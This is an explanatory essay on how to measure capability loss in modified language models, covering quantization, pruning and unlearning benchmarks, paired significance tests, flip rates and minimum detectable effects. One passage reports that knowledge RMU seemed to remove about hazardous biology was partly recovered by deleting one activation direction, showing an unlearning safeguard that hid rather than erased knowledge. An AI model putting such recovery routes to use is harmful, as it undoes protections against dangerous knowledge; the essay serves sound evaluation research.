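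When the procedure has more steps, such as choosing the best of several prompts, the unmodified model should go through every step as if it were the modified one. Any drop in its score comes from the procedure. The experimenter can also keep the questions that the modified model gets right and test the unmodified model on them. If the models are equally good but guess differently, each will score worse on the questions selected using the other.

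*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, adopted the 24-order filter for both WMDP and MMLU. It considers only interventions that keep accuracy on the filtered MMLU questions above 99%, and takes the lowest WMDP score among them. A limit this tight requires a strict filter, because if the questions were chosen from a single run, even an unmodified model could fall below 99% by guessing differently on the re-test.

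### What filtering costs

A filtered set can't show gains, because the unmodified model already scores 100% on it. In the first section's table of 100 questions, the model got 60 right before the modification and 57 after it. A known-item filter would keep only the 60 it got right before. The modified model got 52 of those right, so the measured score would fall by 13 points instead of 3. The filter would remove the five gains, and a modification that had mostly changed uncertain answers in both directions would seem to have done serious damage.

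The questions that remain are also the easiest for that model. This probably makes a target task more demanding, since knowledge that survives 24 reorderings should be harder to remove than a vague association. It also makes a retained task more lenient, because the model is least likely to start getting these questions wrong. Farrell and colleagues filtered both tasks and had also left out MMLU subjects in which the model did poorly, so they may have underestimated the side effects. Their comparison with RMU is less affected, since both methods were tested on the same questions.

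Filtered scores can't be compared with scores on the full benchmark, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note about this experiment. A filtered score of 50% would mean that gemma-2b-it no longer correctly answered 86 questions, or 6.8% of WMDP's biology set. For gemma-2-2b-it, the same score would mean 261 such questions, many of which the older model never reliably answered. Reporting the number of questions along with the percentage reduces this confusion. To compare two models directly, an experimenter has to use the questions that both passed.

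Reordering the options doesn't remove cues in the wording of the answers, because the wording moves with the option. When Farrell and colleagues deleted the questions and showed gemma-2b-it only the options, the model still chose the right one in all 24 orders for 39 of its 172 items, and in at least 20 orders for 72 items. The filter may increase the share of such items, since a cue that works in every order produces the consistency that the filter selects for.

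Using only questions the model already answers correctly suits experiments that measure how much existing knowledge a modification removed, as in unlearning, or that identify which component a known answer depends on. Experiments on compression or fine-tuning should instead use the whole question set with a paired comparison, because gains matter there as well as losses.

Researchers who test unlearning may also need the score on all questions. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that benchmarks such as WMDP require the removal of hazardous knowledge whether or not the model originally had it. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how many of the dangerous questions it can answer now, including those it used to answer inconsistently.

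### Teaching the model the answers first

Experimenters can avoid selecting items by first training the model to answer all of them. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on the 4,000 pairs, then tried to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the models can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning.

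The invented facts still had to be hard to guess. In a trial set of 50 invented authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words such as "echoes" and "whispers". A model could have guessed these details without being taught them, so the researchers assigned each author a birthplace, birth year, genre and other attributes in advance.

They scored the written answers with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the words in the reference answer that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer. The last column below is the difference between the two scores.

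| Model | Before teaching | After teaching | Room to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | 0.364 | 0.985 | 0.621 |
| **Phi-1.5** | 0.440 | 0.869 | 0.429 |

The teaching worked, though less completely for Phi-1.5. The models scored surprisingly high even before they had been taught anything about the authors. One reference answer states that Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of historical fiction. A model that gave the same sentence with "romance" in place of "historical fiction" would be wrong, but it would match eight of the ten words and score 0.8. The floor on this task is therefore about 0.4, and a model that scores 0.4 after unlearning may have forgotten everything it was taught.

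Planted knowledge also lets researchers see what complete forgetting looks like. As a reference, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of each model on only the authors to be retained. For every question about a forgotten author, they divided the average probability that a model gave to several wrong answers by the probability it gave to a reworded right answer, after adjusting both for length. They then used a statistical test to compare the distributions of these ratios in the unlearned and reference models. A low p-value means that the two models still differ. When they tried to remove two authors, none of four simple unlearning methods reached a p-value of 0.05. With more authors to remove, some methods did, but the resulting models were unusable.

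A high p-value is weaker evidence, because it can also come from having too few questions. With two authors and 40 questions, a difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the two cumulative distributions were about 0.30 apart at some point. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a gap of about 0.10 would be enough. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses this measure to compare its unlearned models with TOFU reference models.

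*OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework that brings together TOFU and other unlearning benchmarks, notes that TOFU tests models on the same questions it taught them, which may inflate the scores. OpenUnlearning uses paraphrased questions instead.

The other objection is that invented facts may be too easy to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a critique of unlearning tests for models that handle images and text, argues that facts from fine-tuning are relatively isolated, so an unlearning method may only have to reverse the fine-tuning. Knowledge from the original training may be entangled with much else the model knows. The paper tests this by comparing how fast models forget real faces and landmarks with how fast they forget invented ones.

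### Choosing well-known subjects

In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) avoided fine-tuning by choosing people about whom most models can already answer questions. They took 200 of the most famous people, ranked by how often readers visit their Wikipedia pages, and had GPT-4 write questions about them. They kept only the questions for which LLaMA3 8B's output contained the correct answer. This left 13,131 test items on the people to be forgotten, many of them in adversarial forms, such as with role-playing instructions or in another language.

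RWKU's filter selects items that one model already knows, and it doesn't carry over well to other models. Before any unlearning, the instruction-tuned LLaMA3 8B scored 79.6 out of 100 on the items by ROUGE-L recall, while Phi-3 Mini scored only 51.8, so the benchmark has much less room to show forgetting in Phi-3. One unlearning method, which trains the model to give lower probability to text about the target, reduced LLaMA3's score by 37.7 points and Phi-3's by 30.2. As a share of the starting score, however, Phi-3 lost more (58% against 47%). Anyone who uses RWKU on another model needs to filter the items again with that model.

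RWKU also lacks a reference model, because retraining LLaMA3 without any text about Stephen King would take a lot of compute. An experimenter can measure how far the score falls, but not how far it would fall if the model had forgotten King completely.

The two groups disagree about whom a model should be able to forget. Maini and colleagues question what it would mean to forget a former president or a pop star, and expect most removal requests to come from private people who appear in very few documents. The invented authors in TOFU imitate such people, so the isolation that critics complain about is partly deliberate. Jin and colleagues want to test knowledge from models' original training. *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, follows the same approach and tests unlearning on celebrities. TOFU seems to be the closer imitation of privacy requests from little-known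 people, but it is a poor guide to removing knowledge of a famous novelist or a field of biology.

Newer benchmarks still use planted or widely known facts but test more of what follows from them. According to *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), Eval-DU combines 700 facts about 100 invented people with 48 logical rules, so an experimenter can check whether a model can still deduce a fact it no longer states. Another, GONE, draws real facts from Wikidata and asks about them directly, in reverse, and through chains of several facts.

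In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text with biographies, book passages and test questions inserted at random, and trained matching models without the insertions. An experimenter can therefore remove knowledge that a model acquired through ordinary training and compare the result with a model that never had it. Wei and colleagues also found that models can forget inserted text if it stops appearing during training, so experimenters still have to test the unmodified model before trying to remove the knowledge.

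## How small a change can a task detect?

Even when a model does a task well, a test with too few questions can't distinguish a small loss of ability from chance. In the first section's example, 8 answers went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, at least 8 of the 13 would go from right to wrong 29% of the time. Whether a test can detect a given loss depends on the number of questions, the share of answers that change between right and wrong, and whether the experimenter compares the two models question by question.

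### Why the comparison must be item by item

Kübler and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, then repeated the test with an 8-bit version of the cache, where the model stores intermediate results to reuse as it writes. Accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points, from about 42.4% to 41.6%.

An experimenter who had only the two scores would have to treat them as independent. The variance of an accuracy *a* on *N* questions is *a*(1 − *a*)/*N*, and the variances of two independent scores add up, so the difference has a standard error of

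√(2*a*(1 − *a*)/*N*) = 0.44 points

The fall is 1.8 times the standard error, and chance would produce one that large about 4% of the time.

But the scores aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions. If the test happens to contain hard questions, both scores drop and the difference between them hardly changes. To take advantage of this, the experimenter gives each question a value *D*, which is 1 for a loss, −1 for a gain, and 0 if the mark stayed the same. The average of *D* is the fall in accuracy, *δ*. Since *D*² is 1 for every flip and 0 otherwise, its average is the flip rate, *f*. The variance of *D* is therefore *f* − *δ*², and when the fall is small, the standard error is close to

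√(*f*/*N*)

When 9.03% of the answers flip, the standard error of the paired comparison is 0.19 points, so the same fall is now 4.2 times the standard error. For a typical compressed model, with an accuracy near 50% and a flip rate near 10%, an unpaired comparison would need five times as many questions to be as precise. Experimenters therefore need to keep both models' scores on every question, because the two averages don't show how many answers flipped.

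### McNemar's test

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out that only the items on which two sets of marks disagree matter when deciding whether their averages differ. Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided version of his test. If the modification did not lower accuracy, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the number of losses, *b*, behaves like the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin, where *c* is the number of gains. The p-value is the chance of getting at least *b* heads.

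The 8-bit cache caused 2,283 flips, of which 1,241 were losses and 1,042 were gains. If losses and gains were equally likely, the expected number of losses would be 1,141.5, with a standard deviation of √2,283/2, or 23.9. The observed number is 99.5 higher, or 4.2 standard deviations above the expected number. The exact p-value is 0.000017, or about 1 in 59,000.

The one-sided test needs at least five flips to give a significant result at the usual 5% level. Five losses and no gains give a p-value of 1/32, or 3%, while four losses and no gains give 6%. The one-sided test suits compression, where the only question is whether the model got worse. An experimenter who wants to find changes in either direction needs the two-sided test, which doubles the p-value.

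The table below gives some of the group's results. The first five rows are for the 8B model and the last two for Llama-3.3 70B Instruct, on 20,282 questions.

| Change | Flip rate | Losses | Gains | Accuracy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same command, second run** | 1.31% | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| **Different processor** | 2.73% | 327 | 363 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| **8-bit floating-point version (FP8)** | 8.71% | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
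| **8-bit cache** | 9.03% | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.000017 |
| **4-bit weights** | 12.63% | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| **70B, 8-bit weights and activations** | 4.18% | 485 | 362 | −0.61 | 0.000013 |
| **70B, 8-bit cache** | 4.18% | 453 | 395 | −0.29 | 0.025 |

The group made four changes that in theory should not affect the answers: a second run, different software, a different processor, and one processor instead of eight. Each flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the marks, and the test correctly flagged none of the four changes. Almost all the flips in the second run (328 of 331) were on MATH, a set of hard problems for which the model writes out a solution, and none were on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

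Based on the last row, the paper claims that it can confidently attribute even a 0.3-point fall to real damage, which seems too strong. Kübler and colleagues ran three tests on each model and called it degraded if any of them gave a p-value below 5%. The first pools all the questions, as in the table. The second tests whether the most pronounced fall on any single benchmark is larger than chance would produce, and gave a p-value of 0.046 here. The third, Fisher's method, combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks, and gave 0.076. Running three tests could in the worst case raise the false positive rate to 15% per model, and the group compared 17 models with their originals. One false positive would not be surprising, and this result is a likely candidate. The evidence for the 0.61-point loss is much stronger.

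Another candidate, a version of the 8B model with 8-bit weights, had 577 losses and 549 gains overall, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.21). But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it had 17 losses and 4 gains, enough for the second and third tests to flag it. In the group's simulations, pooling worked best when a modification damaged every task equally, and the test for a single large fall worked best when the modification damaged only one. Experimenters should therefore choose a test before looking at the results, based on which kind of damage is more likely.

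### What flips are good for

As the first section described, Dutta and colleagues found that quantization can change many answers while accuracy barely moves, partly because models change more of their wrong answers than their right ones. But the gains and losses may not cancel out exactly. On a four-option question, a changed wrong answer becomes right about a third of the time, or slightly more often. The 4-bit Llama2-70b they measured changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, gains and losses would cancel out at an accuracy of 47%. A more accurate model would lose more than it gained, unless well over a third of its changed wrong answers became right.

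The flip rate can reveal changes that accuracy misses. As the group removed more of the last layers of Llama2-13b, the flip rate on MMLU rose steadily, while accuracy hardly changed at first. Flips also closely tracked KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original's (rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU).

They then used MT-Bench to test whether users would notice. It has 80 two-part questions, which models answer in free text and GPT-4 marks out of ten. The original Llama2-70b scored 7.43, and its six quantized versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. They also read the answers of an 8-bit and a 4-bit version whose MMLU accuracy was within 1% of the original's, and found problems on about 30 questions. For example, the 4-bit version did not begin a story with the sentence it was given.

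This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. One 8-bit version of Llama2-13b scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, against 6.52 for the original, and Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's marking. The same noise could explain part of the fall in the 70b model, especially because all six versions share one baseline score, which may have been high by luck. They also acknowledge that their reading of the answers was subjective, and that flips are only a warning and may not lead to visible degradation.

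Kübler and colleagues, who prefer the balance of losses and gains, tested two rules of thumb from the earlier paper. By the first, a model has degraded if its accuracy falls by more than 2 points, and by the second, if at least 5% of its answers flip. The flip rule raises a false alarm for the FP8 version of the 8B model, which lost no accuracy. Both rules miss the degradation of the 70B model with 8-bit weights and activations, which lost 0.61 points of accuracy although only 4.18% of its answers flipped. Kübler and colleagues add that there is no principled way to decide how many flips a harmless change should cause, whereas losses should make up half of the flips if accuracy has not changed.

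The last point is only partly right, because an experimenter can measure how many flips harmless changes cause. On the 8B model, their flip rate was at most 2.8%, a third of the rate for the FP8 version. So the FP8 version did change the model's behaviour, even though it didn't reduce accuracy. This matters to a company that tested its product with the original model, because those tests may no longer apply.

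### The minimum detectable effect

The flip rate is also useful for planning a test, because the minimum detectable effect depends on it. Experimenters usually want to find a true change of that size 80% of the time. Zhuang and colleagues adapted the formula, which comes from medical statistics, to quantization. It follows from the standard error of a paired comparison:

1. A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a change significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
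2. The measured change varies around the true one. For 80% of measurements to pass that threshold, the true change has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it.
3. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, or

2.8 × √(*f*/*N*)

The table gives the result in percentage points.

| Items | 5% of answers flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | not possible | 8.9 | 12.5 |
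| **198** | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| **500** | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| **7,840** | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The second row has the same number of items as GPQA Diamond, a widely used subset of GPQA. At a 10% flip rate, GPQA Diamond can reliably detect only changes of more than 6 points. Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many items. The top left cell has no value because the formula gives 6.3 points, but accuracy can't fall by more than 5 points if only 5% of the answers flip. A one-sided test replaces the 2.8 in the formula with about 2.5.

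A given fall in accuracy is harder to detect when more answers flip. A 1-point fall on 7,840 items means 78 more losses than gains. If 5% of the answers flip, there are 392 flips, and the excess of 78 losses is 4 standard errors. If 20% flip, there are 1,568 flips, and the same excess is only 2 standard errors.

The experimenter has to estimate the flip rate beforehand, which depends on the answer format as well as the modification. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B flipped 10.3% of answers on MMLU-Pro when it chose among the listed options, but 20.6% when it wrote out its answers. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems, Dutta and colleagues found that between 12% and 30% of answers flipped. An estimate from a multiple-choice test is therefore likely to be too low for a task with long written answers.

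Zhuang and colleagues recommend stating the assumed flip rate, the number of items and the resulting minimum detectable effect before the test. They recommend then checking the assumed flip rate against the upper end of the margin of error for the observed rate. If 50 of 500 answers flip, the observed rate is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 13%, which would raise the minimum detectable effect from 4.0 to 4.5 points.

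### A pilot audit of 4-bit models

The ARC-Easy scores in the second section come from a pilot audit by Zhuang and colleagues, who also tested the same four models on 500 questions from each of three other benchmarks. The largest of the 16 changes was a 3.2-point drop in accuracy for OPT-2.7B on WinoGrande, a two-option test in which the model works out what a word refers to. All 16 changes were smaller than the minimum detectable effect at a 10% flip rate, which is 4.0 points.

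The group did not keep the scores for each question, so it can't run McNemar's test or check the assumed flip rate of 10%. If the rate were 5%, the minimum detectable effect would be 2.8 points, and the fall on WinoGrande would exceed it.

The minimum detectable effect is also not the right threshold for judging a change that has already been measured, as the paper warns. A measured change is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. On 500 items at a 10% flip rate, that is 2.8 points, whereas the minimum detectable effect is 4.0. The fall on WinoGrande is 16 questions. If 50 answers flipped, 33 were losses and 17 were gains, for a two-sided p-value of about 3%. Taken alone, the fall is therefore significant even though it is below the minimum detectable effect, but one such result among 16 comparisons could easily be chance.

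The pattern in the smaller changes is also hard to judge. Both 7B models lost between 0.4 and 0.8 points on all four benchmarks. If the eight scores were independent and each equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all eight falling would be 1 in 256, but scores from the same model aren't independent.

A non-significant result can show, at most, that any loss is probably smaller than a certain size. The right way to report this is with a confidence interval. The FP8 version of Llama-3.1 8B gained 0.04 points with a standard error of 0.19, so its 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.4. This is good evidence that it lost very little. With 500 questions and a 10% flip rate, the interval around the same gain would include a loss of almost 3 points, so the experimenter could not call the modification harmless.

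### The wording of the prompt

Zhuang and colleagues also tested MMLU with three prompt templates that differed in details such as whether they used "Question:" or "Q:". The same model's accuracy varied by 2 to 10 points between templates, at least as much as quantization changed it on most benchmarks. They conclude that experimenters must settle on one template before comparing models.

That is sound advice, but the figures support it only weakly. Each template had only 50 questions, so a range of 10 points is a difference of five answers. Two of the four models also scored near chance on MMLU, where changing the template may only change their guesses. Earlier work by Sclar and colleagues provides better evidence. According to Zhuang and colleagues, it found that changes in formatting could move accuracy by up to 76 points.

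Giving both models the same template keeps differences between templates from affecting the comparison, but the result then holds only for that template. A modification could make a model worse at following one layout without affecting how it follows another. To reduce this risk, an experimenter can give both models every question in several templates and average each model's marks for each question. The averaging has to come before the significance test, because versions of the same question don't count as separate questions.

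### Which items carry information?

McNemar's test doesn't use items that both models get right or both get wrong. Kübler and colleagues show that removing these items would not change the test's power, because the fall in accuracy and its standard error would grow by the same factor. An experimenter doesn't know beforehand which items the modification will flip, but can look for items that the unmodified model solves only some of the time. If a model solves an item with probability *q*, two runs will disagree on it with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). That is 50% for an item it solves half the time, 18% for one it solves nine times in ten, and zero for one it always or never solves.

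When the group tried this on MMLU-Pro, 5,604 of the 12,032 questions got the same mark in all ten runs (see the first section). Removing these should leave 6,428, but the paper calculates its flip rates from a set of 6,807 and does not explain the difference. The reduced set kept 86% of the flips that 4-bit quantization caused and 89% of those from the 8-bit cache.

If the dropped flips have the same mix of losses and gains as the others, keeping 86% of the flips raises the minimum detectable effect by only 8%. Removing the same number of questions at random would raise it by about a third. But the ten screening runs took over 120,000 answers, and each later comparison saves fewer than 6,000 answers per model. An experimenter therefore saves computing time only after testing more than 20 modified models, unless someone has already published the list of questions.

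This advice suits quantization, which disturbs all the weights a little and mostly changes close decisions. It can be badly misleading for modifications that target specific knowledge. Trimming removes the items that the model answers correctly with high confidence. A known-item filter keeps those same items, and they test the knowledge that unlearning is supposed to remove.

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions in its own words. It always gets 400 right, gets another 300 right half the time, and never gets the other 300 right. An unlearning method then removes all the uncertain knowledge and none of the secure knowledge:

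| Question set | Right before | Right after | Apparent forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 1,000 questions** | 550 | 400 | 27% |
| **Only the 300 uncertain ones** | 150 | 0 | 100% |
| **Only the 400 secure ones** | 400 | 400 | 0% |

The method seems to have worked perfectly when measured on the trimmed set, but the model still knows everything it used to know well. Conversely, if an ablation destroyed 100 of the secure facts and nothing else, the score on the trimmed set would not change.

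Trimming is safe only if the damage is spread widely and falls mainly on uncertain answers. An experimenter can check this by putting a random sample of the discarded items back into the test. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, 4-bit quantization flipped about 6% or 7% of the discarded items, compared with 31% of the others. A much higher rate among the discarded items would mean that the modification had also affected answers the model was sure of, and that the trimmed set was the wrong test for that modification.

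### Answers that vary from run to run

So far, each model has answered each question once. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Developers usually run them with some randomness, so the same model may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. Evaluators often repeat small tests several times to average out this variation.

Repeated answers to the same question don't count as extra items. If the 8 losses and 5 gains from the first section came up identically in ten runs, counting them as 80 losses and 50 gains would lower the p-value from 29% to about 0.5% without adding any information. Kübler and colleagues instead average each model's marks on each question, which gives a score between 0 and 1. They then use a permutation test, which swaps the two models' scores on a random selection of questions, recalculates the average difference, and repeats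 this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of these shuffled differences that are at least as large as the real one.

They applied this test to gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model answered each question from GPQA and AIME25 (a set of 30 contest maths problems) 24 times. It scored 0.47 points higher in a second round of testing than in the first, and 0.16 points lower with an 8-bit cache. Neither difference was significant. Restricting the model to 32,000 tokens of text instead of 128,000 lowered its score by 7 points, which the test detected easily (p = 0.00001).

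Repeated runs remove only part of the noise. Let *W* be the variance from run to run, added up for both models and averaged over the items. Let *V* be the variance between items in how much the modification really changes the model's chance of solving them. With *R* runs of each model, the minimum detectable effect is

2.8 × √((*V* + *W*/*R*)/*N*)

Suppose an unchanged model flips 20% of its answers between runs, so *W* is 0.20, and the modification typically raises or lowers the chance of solving an item by 10 percentage points, so *V* is 0.01. With 198 items, the minimum detectable effect is 9.1 points with one run, 3.7 with eight runs, and 2.7 with 24. More runs cannot bring it below 2.0 points, so detecting a smaller effect requires more items.

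Turning the randomness off doesn't make a reasoning model fully repeatable. Computers round the result of each calculation, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order of the additions depends on the processor, the software, and how many requests the computer handles at once. This difference occasionally changes the next word, which can change everything the model writes after it. This is more likely to happen in a long answer, which probably explains why nearly all the flips in the repeat run of the 8B model were on MATH.

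Kübler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which found that changes of this kind could move the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%. On a test of 30 problems, 9 points is fewer than three answers. If a quantized reasoning model and its original are each run once on such a test, the quantized model could score that much lower even if quantization did no damage.

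### Agent tasks and very small tests

The problem is worst for agents, systems in which a model uses tools over many steps to complete a task. Johnson and Helm (2026) note in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* that testing one agent on a full benchmark regularly costs more than $2,000. One of their two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, has only 89 tasks. If 20% of the outcomes flip, it can reliably detect only changes of 13 points or more. At the same flip rate, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, can detect changes of about 6 points or more.

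Pairing and repetition help here too. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested changes to agents' written instructions and surrounding software rather than to the models themselves, but their design would also suit a modified model. They changed one thing at a time, used the same 1,872 test items throughout, and ran every combination three times. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled whole items with all their runs, so repeated runs did not count as independent evidence.

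Item-level records can also uncover effects that cancel out. In one of their comparisons, on a maths benchmark, a set of instructions had an average effect of almost zero because it raised the score by 6.60 points on 53 items and lowered it by 4.93 points on the other 71. But groups this small need caution. With single runs, a 6.6-point gain on 53 items would be a net gain of only three or four answers, which is too few to be significant under McNemar's test even if there are no losses. Averaging three runs makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive.

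Another way to save money is to test models on a few especially informative items. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested several methods of selecting them. They measured how far apart two models must be on the full benchmark for the selected items to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 items from MMLU-Pro, no method could consistently rank models 3.5 points apart. Ranking models with similar scores often required as many as 250 items, and with that many, a random selection did about as well.

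Even 250 items may be too few for a before-and-after comparison, because ranking two models correctly 80% of the time requires a true difference of only 0.84 standard errors, while finding a significant difference 80% of the time requires 2.80. However, a modified model usually agrees with its original on far more items than two unrelated models do, which makes the standard error smaller.

Some of these methods use item response theory, a statistical approach from educational testing. It uses the results of many earlier systems to estimate how difficult each task is and how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. The method then estimates a new system's ability from its results on a few tasks and uses that estimate to predict its score on the whole benchmark. Johnson and Helm found that with 20 randomly chosen tasks, the prediction was off by an average of 4.8 points on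 SWE-bench Verified and 5.2 on Terminal-Bench. When the method chose each task based on the results so far, the average errors fell to 3.4 and 3.9 points.

Errors of this size are acceptable for placing a new agent on a leaderboard, but most effects of quantization are smaller. The method also predicts a total score rather than a paired change, and it assumes a system's successes and failures follow from one overall level of ability. Johnson and Helm tested it on agents from public leaderboards, not on deliberately damaged ones. A model that has lost one skill may fail easy tasks that depend on it and still complete much harder ones. Predictions based on other systems could then be badly wrong, so the experimenter has to run the tasks that need that skill.

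## Does a lower score mean a lost capability?

A significance test can show that a modified model scores lower than the original, but not why. When Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.3 70B Instruct quantized to 4 bits, it answered 17.7% of the questions correctly, against 57.2% for the original. With 9,383 losses and 1,380 gains, the p-value was practically zero. Quantization was probably not the main cause of the drop. The group had run the model in vLLM, a program for serving language models, and they suspect a bug there because the drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the model in a different program.

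The 70B model's scores looked suspicious. Two smaller 4-bit models in the same study had lost only 1.7 and 0.9 points. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple instructions about the form of its answer, the 70B model fell from 89% to 13%, while the 4-bit 8B model still scored 71%. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the 70B model did about as well as guessing. When a large model fails at almost everything, including tasks a much smaller model does easily, a fault in the set-up is more likely than the loss of every skill at once.

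A lower score can have four kinds of cause:

- The knowledge or skill is gone.
- The model still has it, but the test's prompt no longer brings it out.
- The model gives the right answer in a form that the marking rule misses.
- The model declines to answer, or the software that runs it is faulty.

All four turn right answers into wrong ones, so the flips alone don't tell them apart.

### When a skill really is weaker

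One probable case of real loss is a pruned version of Llama-3.1 8B, which Kübler and colleagues compared with the original base model:

| Benchmark | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| **MATH (written solutions)** | 19.0% | 12.7% |
| **MMLU-Pro (listed options)** | 32.9% | 29.4% |
| **BBH, reasoning problems (listed options)** | 46.4% | 46.5% |
| **IFEval (following instructions)** | 8.0% | 13.3% |

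The pruned model did not get worse at following instructions or choosing among listed options, so trouble with the format is unlikely to explain its lower MMLU-Pro score. The cause of its lower MATH score is less clear, because a program has to find the final answer in a written solution, and the paper does not report how often this failed.

Researchers sometimes infer lost knowledge from the questions a model stops answering correctly. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of Qwen-2-7B on MATH from 46.2% to 39.7%, and 9.1% of the questions went from right to wrong. The paper argues that because 9.1% exceeds the net fall of 6.5 points, the cause was mainly forgotten knowledge. But the share of questions that go from right to wrong can never be smaller than the net fall, whatever the cause. The difference implies only that about 2.6% of the questions went from wrong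 to right. The paper also notes that the original model tends to write longer answers and draw on background knowledge, while the fine-tuned one keeps to the immediate problem, so the fine-tuned model may have kept its knowledge and stopped using it.

Some correct answers also come and go during training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested eight saved copies of each model from different stages of post-training. On average, for up to 25% of the questions in a benchmark, at least one copy answered correctly but the final model did not. This can happen by chance, even if the model hasn't forgotten how to solve the questions. If every copy has the same one-in-five chance of solving a question, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first seven succeeds and the eighth fails.

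### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that many drops in score reflect a loss of task alignment, meaning that the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. They trained models on a synthesized dataset to control what the models had learned, then tracked performance as training on a new task began. They found that the first few training steps on the new task could disrupt the model's alignment with the old one.

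As a remedy, they froze the model's bottom layers, which process the input first, while it learned the new task. This substantially improved performance in four continual-learning settings. But the improvement alone doesn't prove that the knowledge had survived in unfrozen models, because freezing layers could also protect knowledge stored in them that would otherwise be lost.

Trying to recover a capability gives better evidence of whether it was lost. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), earlier studies restored capabilities that had seemed lost by changing the prompt or by training briefly on a few old examples. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes this to shallow damage. Because the damage mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, retraining only the output layers can repair it.

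Suppose a model has been trained to give the birthplaces of 1,000 invented people, and training on another task lowers its score from 95% to 10%. An experimenter then retrains it on 50 of those people and tests it on the other 950. If it now scores 90%, it must have kept most of the birthplaces, because it couldn't have inferred them from the 50 examples. If it still scores 10%, the facts may be gone, or 50 examples may be too few to make the model produce them. Recovery can therefore show that the knowledge survived, but failure to recover is weaker evidence that it was lost.

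### Right answers that the marking misses

As the second section described, the code-tuned models that Harmon and colleagues tested seemed to have forgotten a lot because they wrote their answers inside code. Kübler and colleagues found a marking fault that affected an unmodified model. The original Llama-3.3 70B scored close to zero on MATH, where the 8B model scored 45%, because the marking program could not parse its answers. They left MATH out of the 70B comparison. If they had kept it, no compressed version could have scored noticeably worse, and a version that happened to write its answers in the expected form would have seemed to learn mathematics.

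An answer can also have the right form but depend little on the question. One example is the gemma-2b-it of Farrell and colleagues, which answered "A" on 62% of the questions after RMU. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, this habit is compatible with very different amounts of knowledge:

| Model that answers "A" 62% of the time | Right answer is A | Right answer is B, C or D | Overall |
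|---|---|---|---|
| **Knows nothing** | 62% | 13% | 25% |
| **Knows every answer but often writes "A" anyway** | 100% | 51% | 63% |

The habit can therefore lower a model's score by up to 37 points without any loss of knowledge. Splitting the score by the position of the right answer helps to distinguish this habit from lost knowledge.

RMU did not lower gemma-2b-it's score on unrelated MMLU questions, so the model could still answer multiple-choice questions in general. It seems to have trouble only when the topic is hazardous biology. Farrell and colleagues cite Arditi and Chughtai, who deleted a single direction from the model's activations and recovered a significant fraction of the knowledge that RMU had apparently removed. They suggested that RMU works partly by detecting harmful prompts and then overwriting the model's internal state. This is evidence that RMU hid at least some of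 the knowledge rather than erasing it.

Wrong answers can also help show whether a modification destroyed a fact or replaced it with a different belief. Farrell and colleagues point out that a model that has lost a fact should guess inconsistently across the 24 orders of the options, while one with a different belief should give the same wrong answer each time. In one of their case studies, setting a single feature to about −20 moved more than 99% of the probability from the right answer, A, to a wrong one, C. A model that had lost the fact should have become unsure instead. They say it isn't yet clear whether destroying or replacing a fact is easier or more desirable.

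### Models that decline to answer

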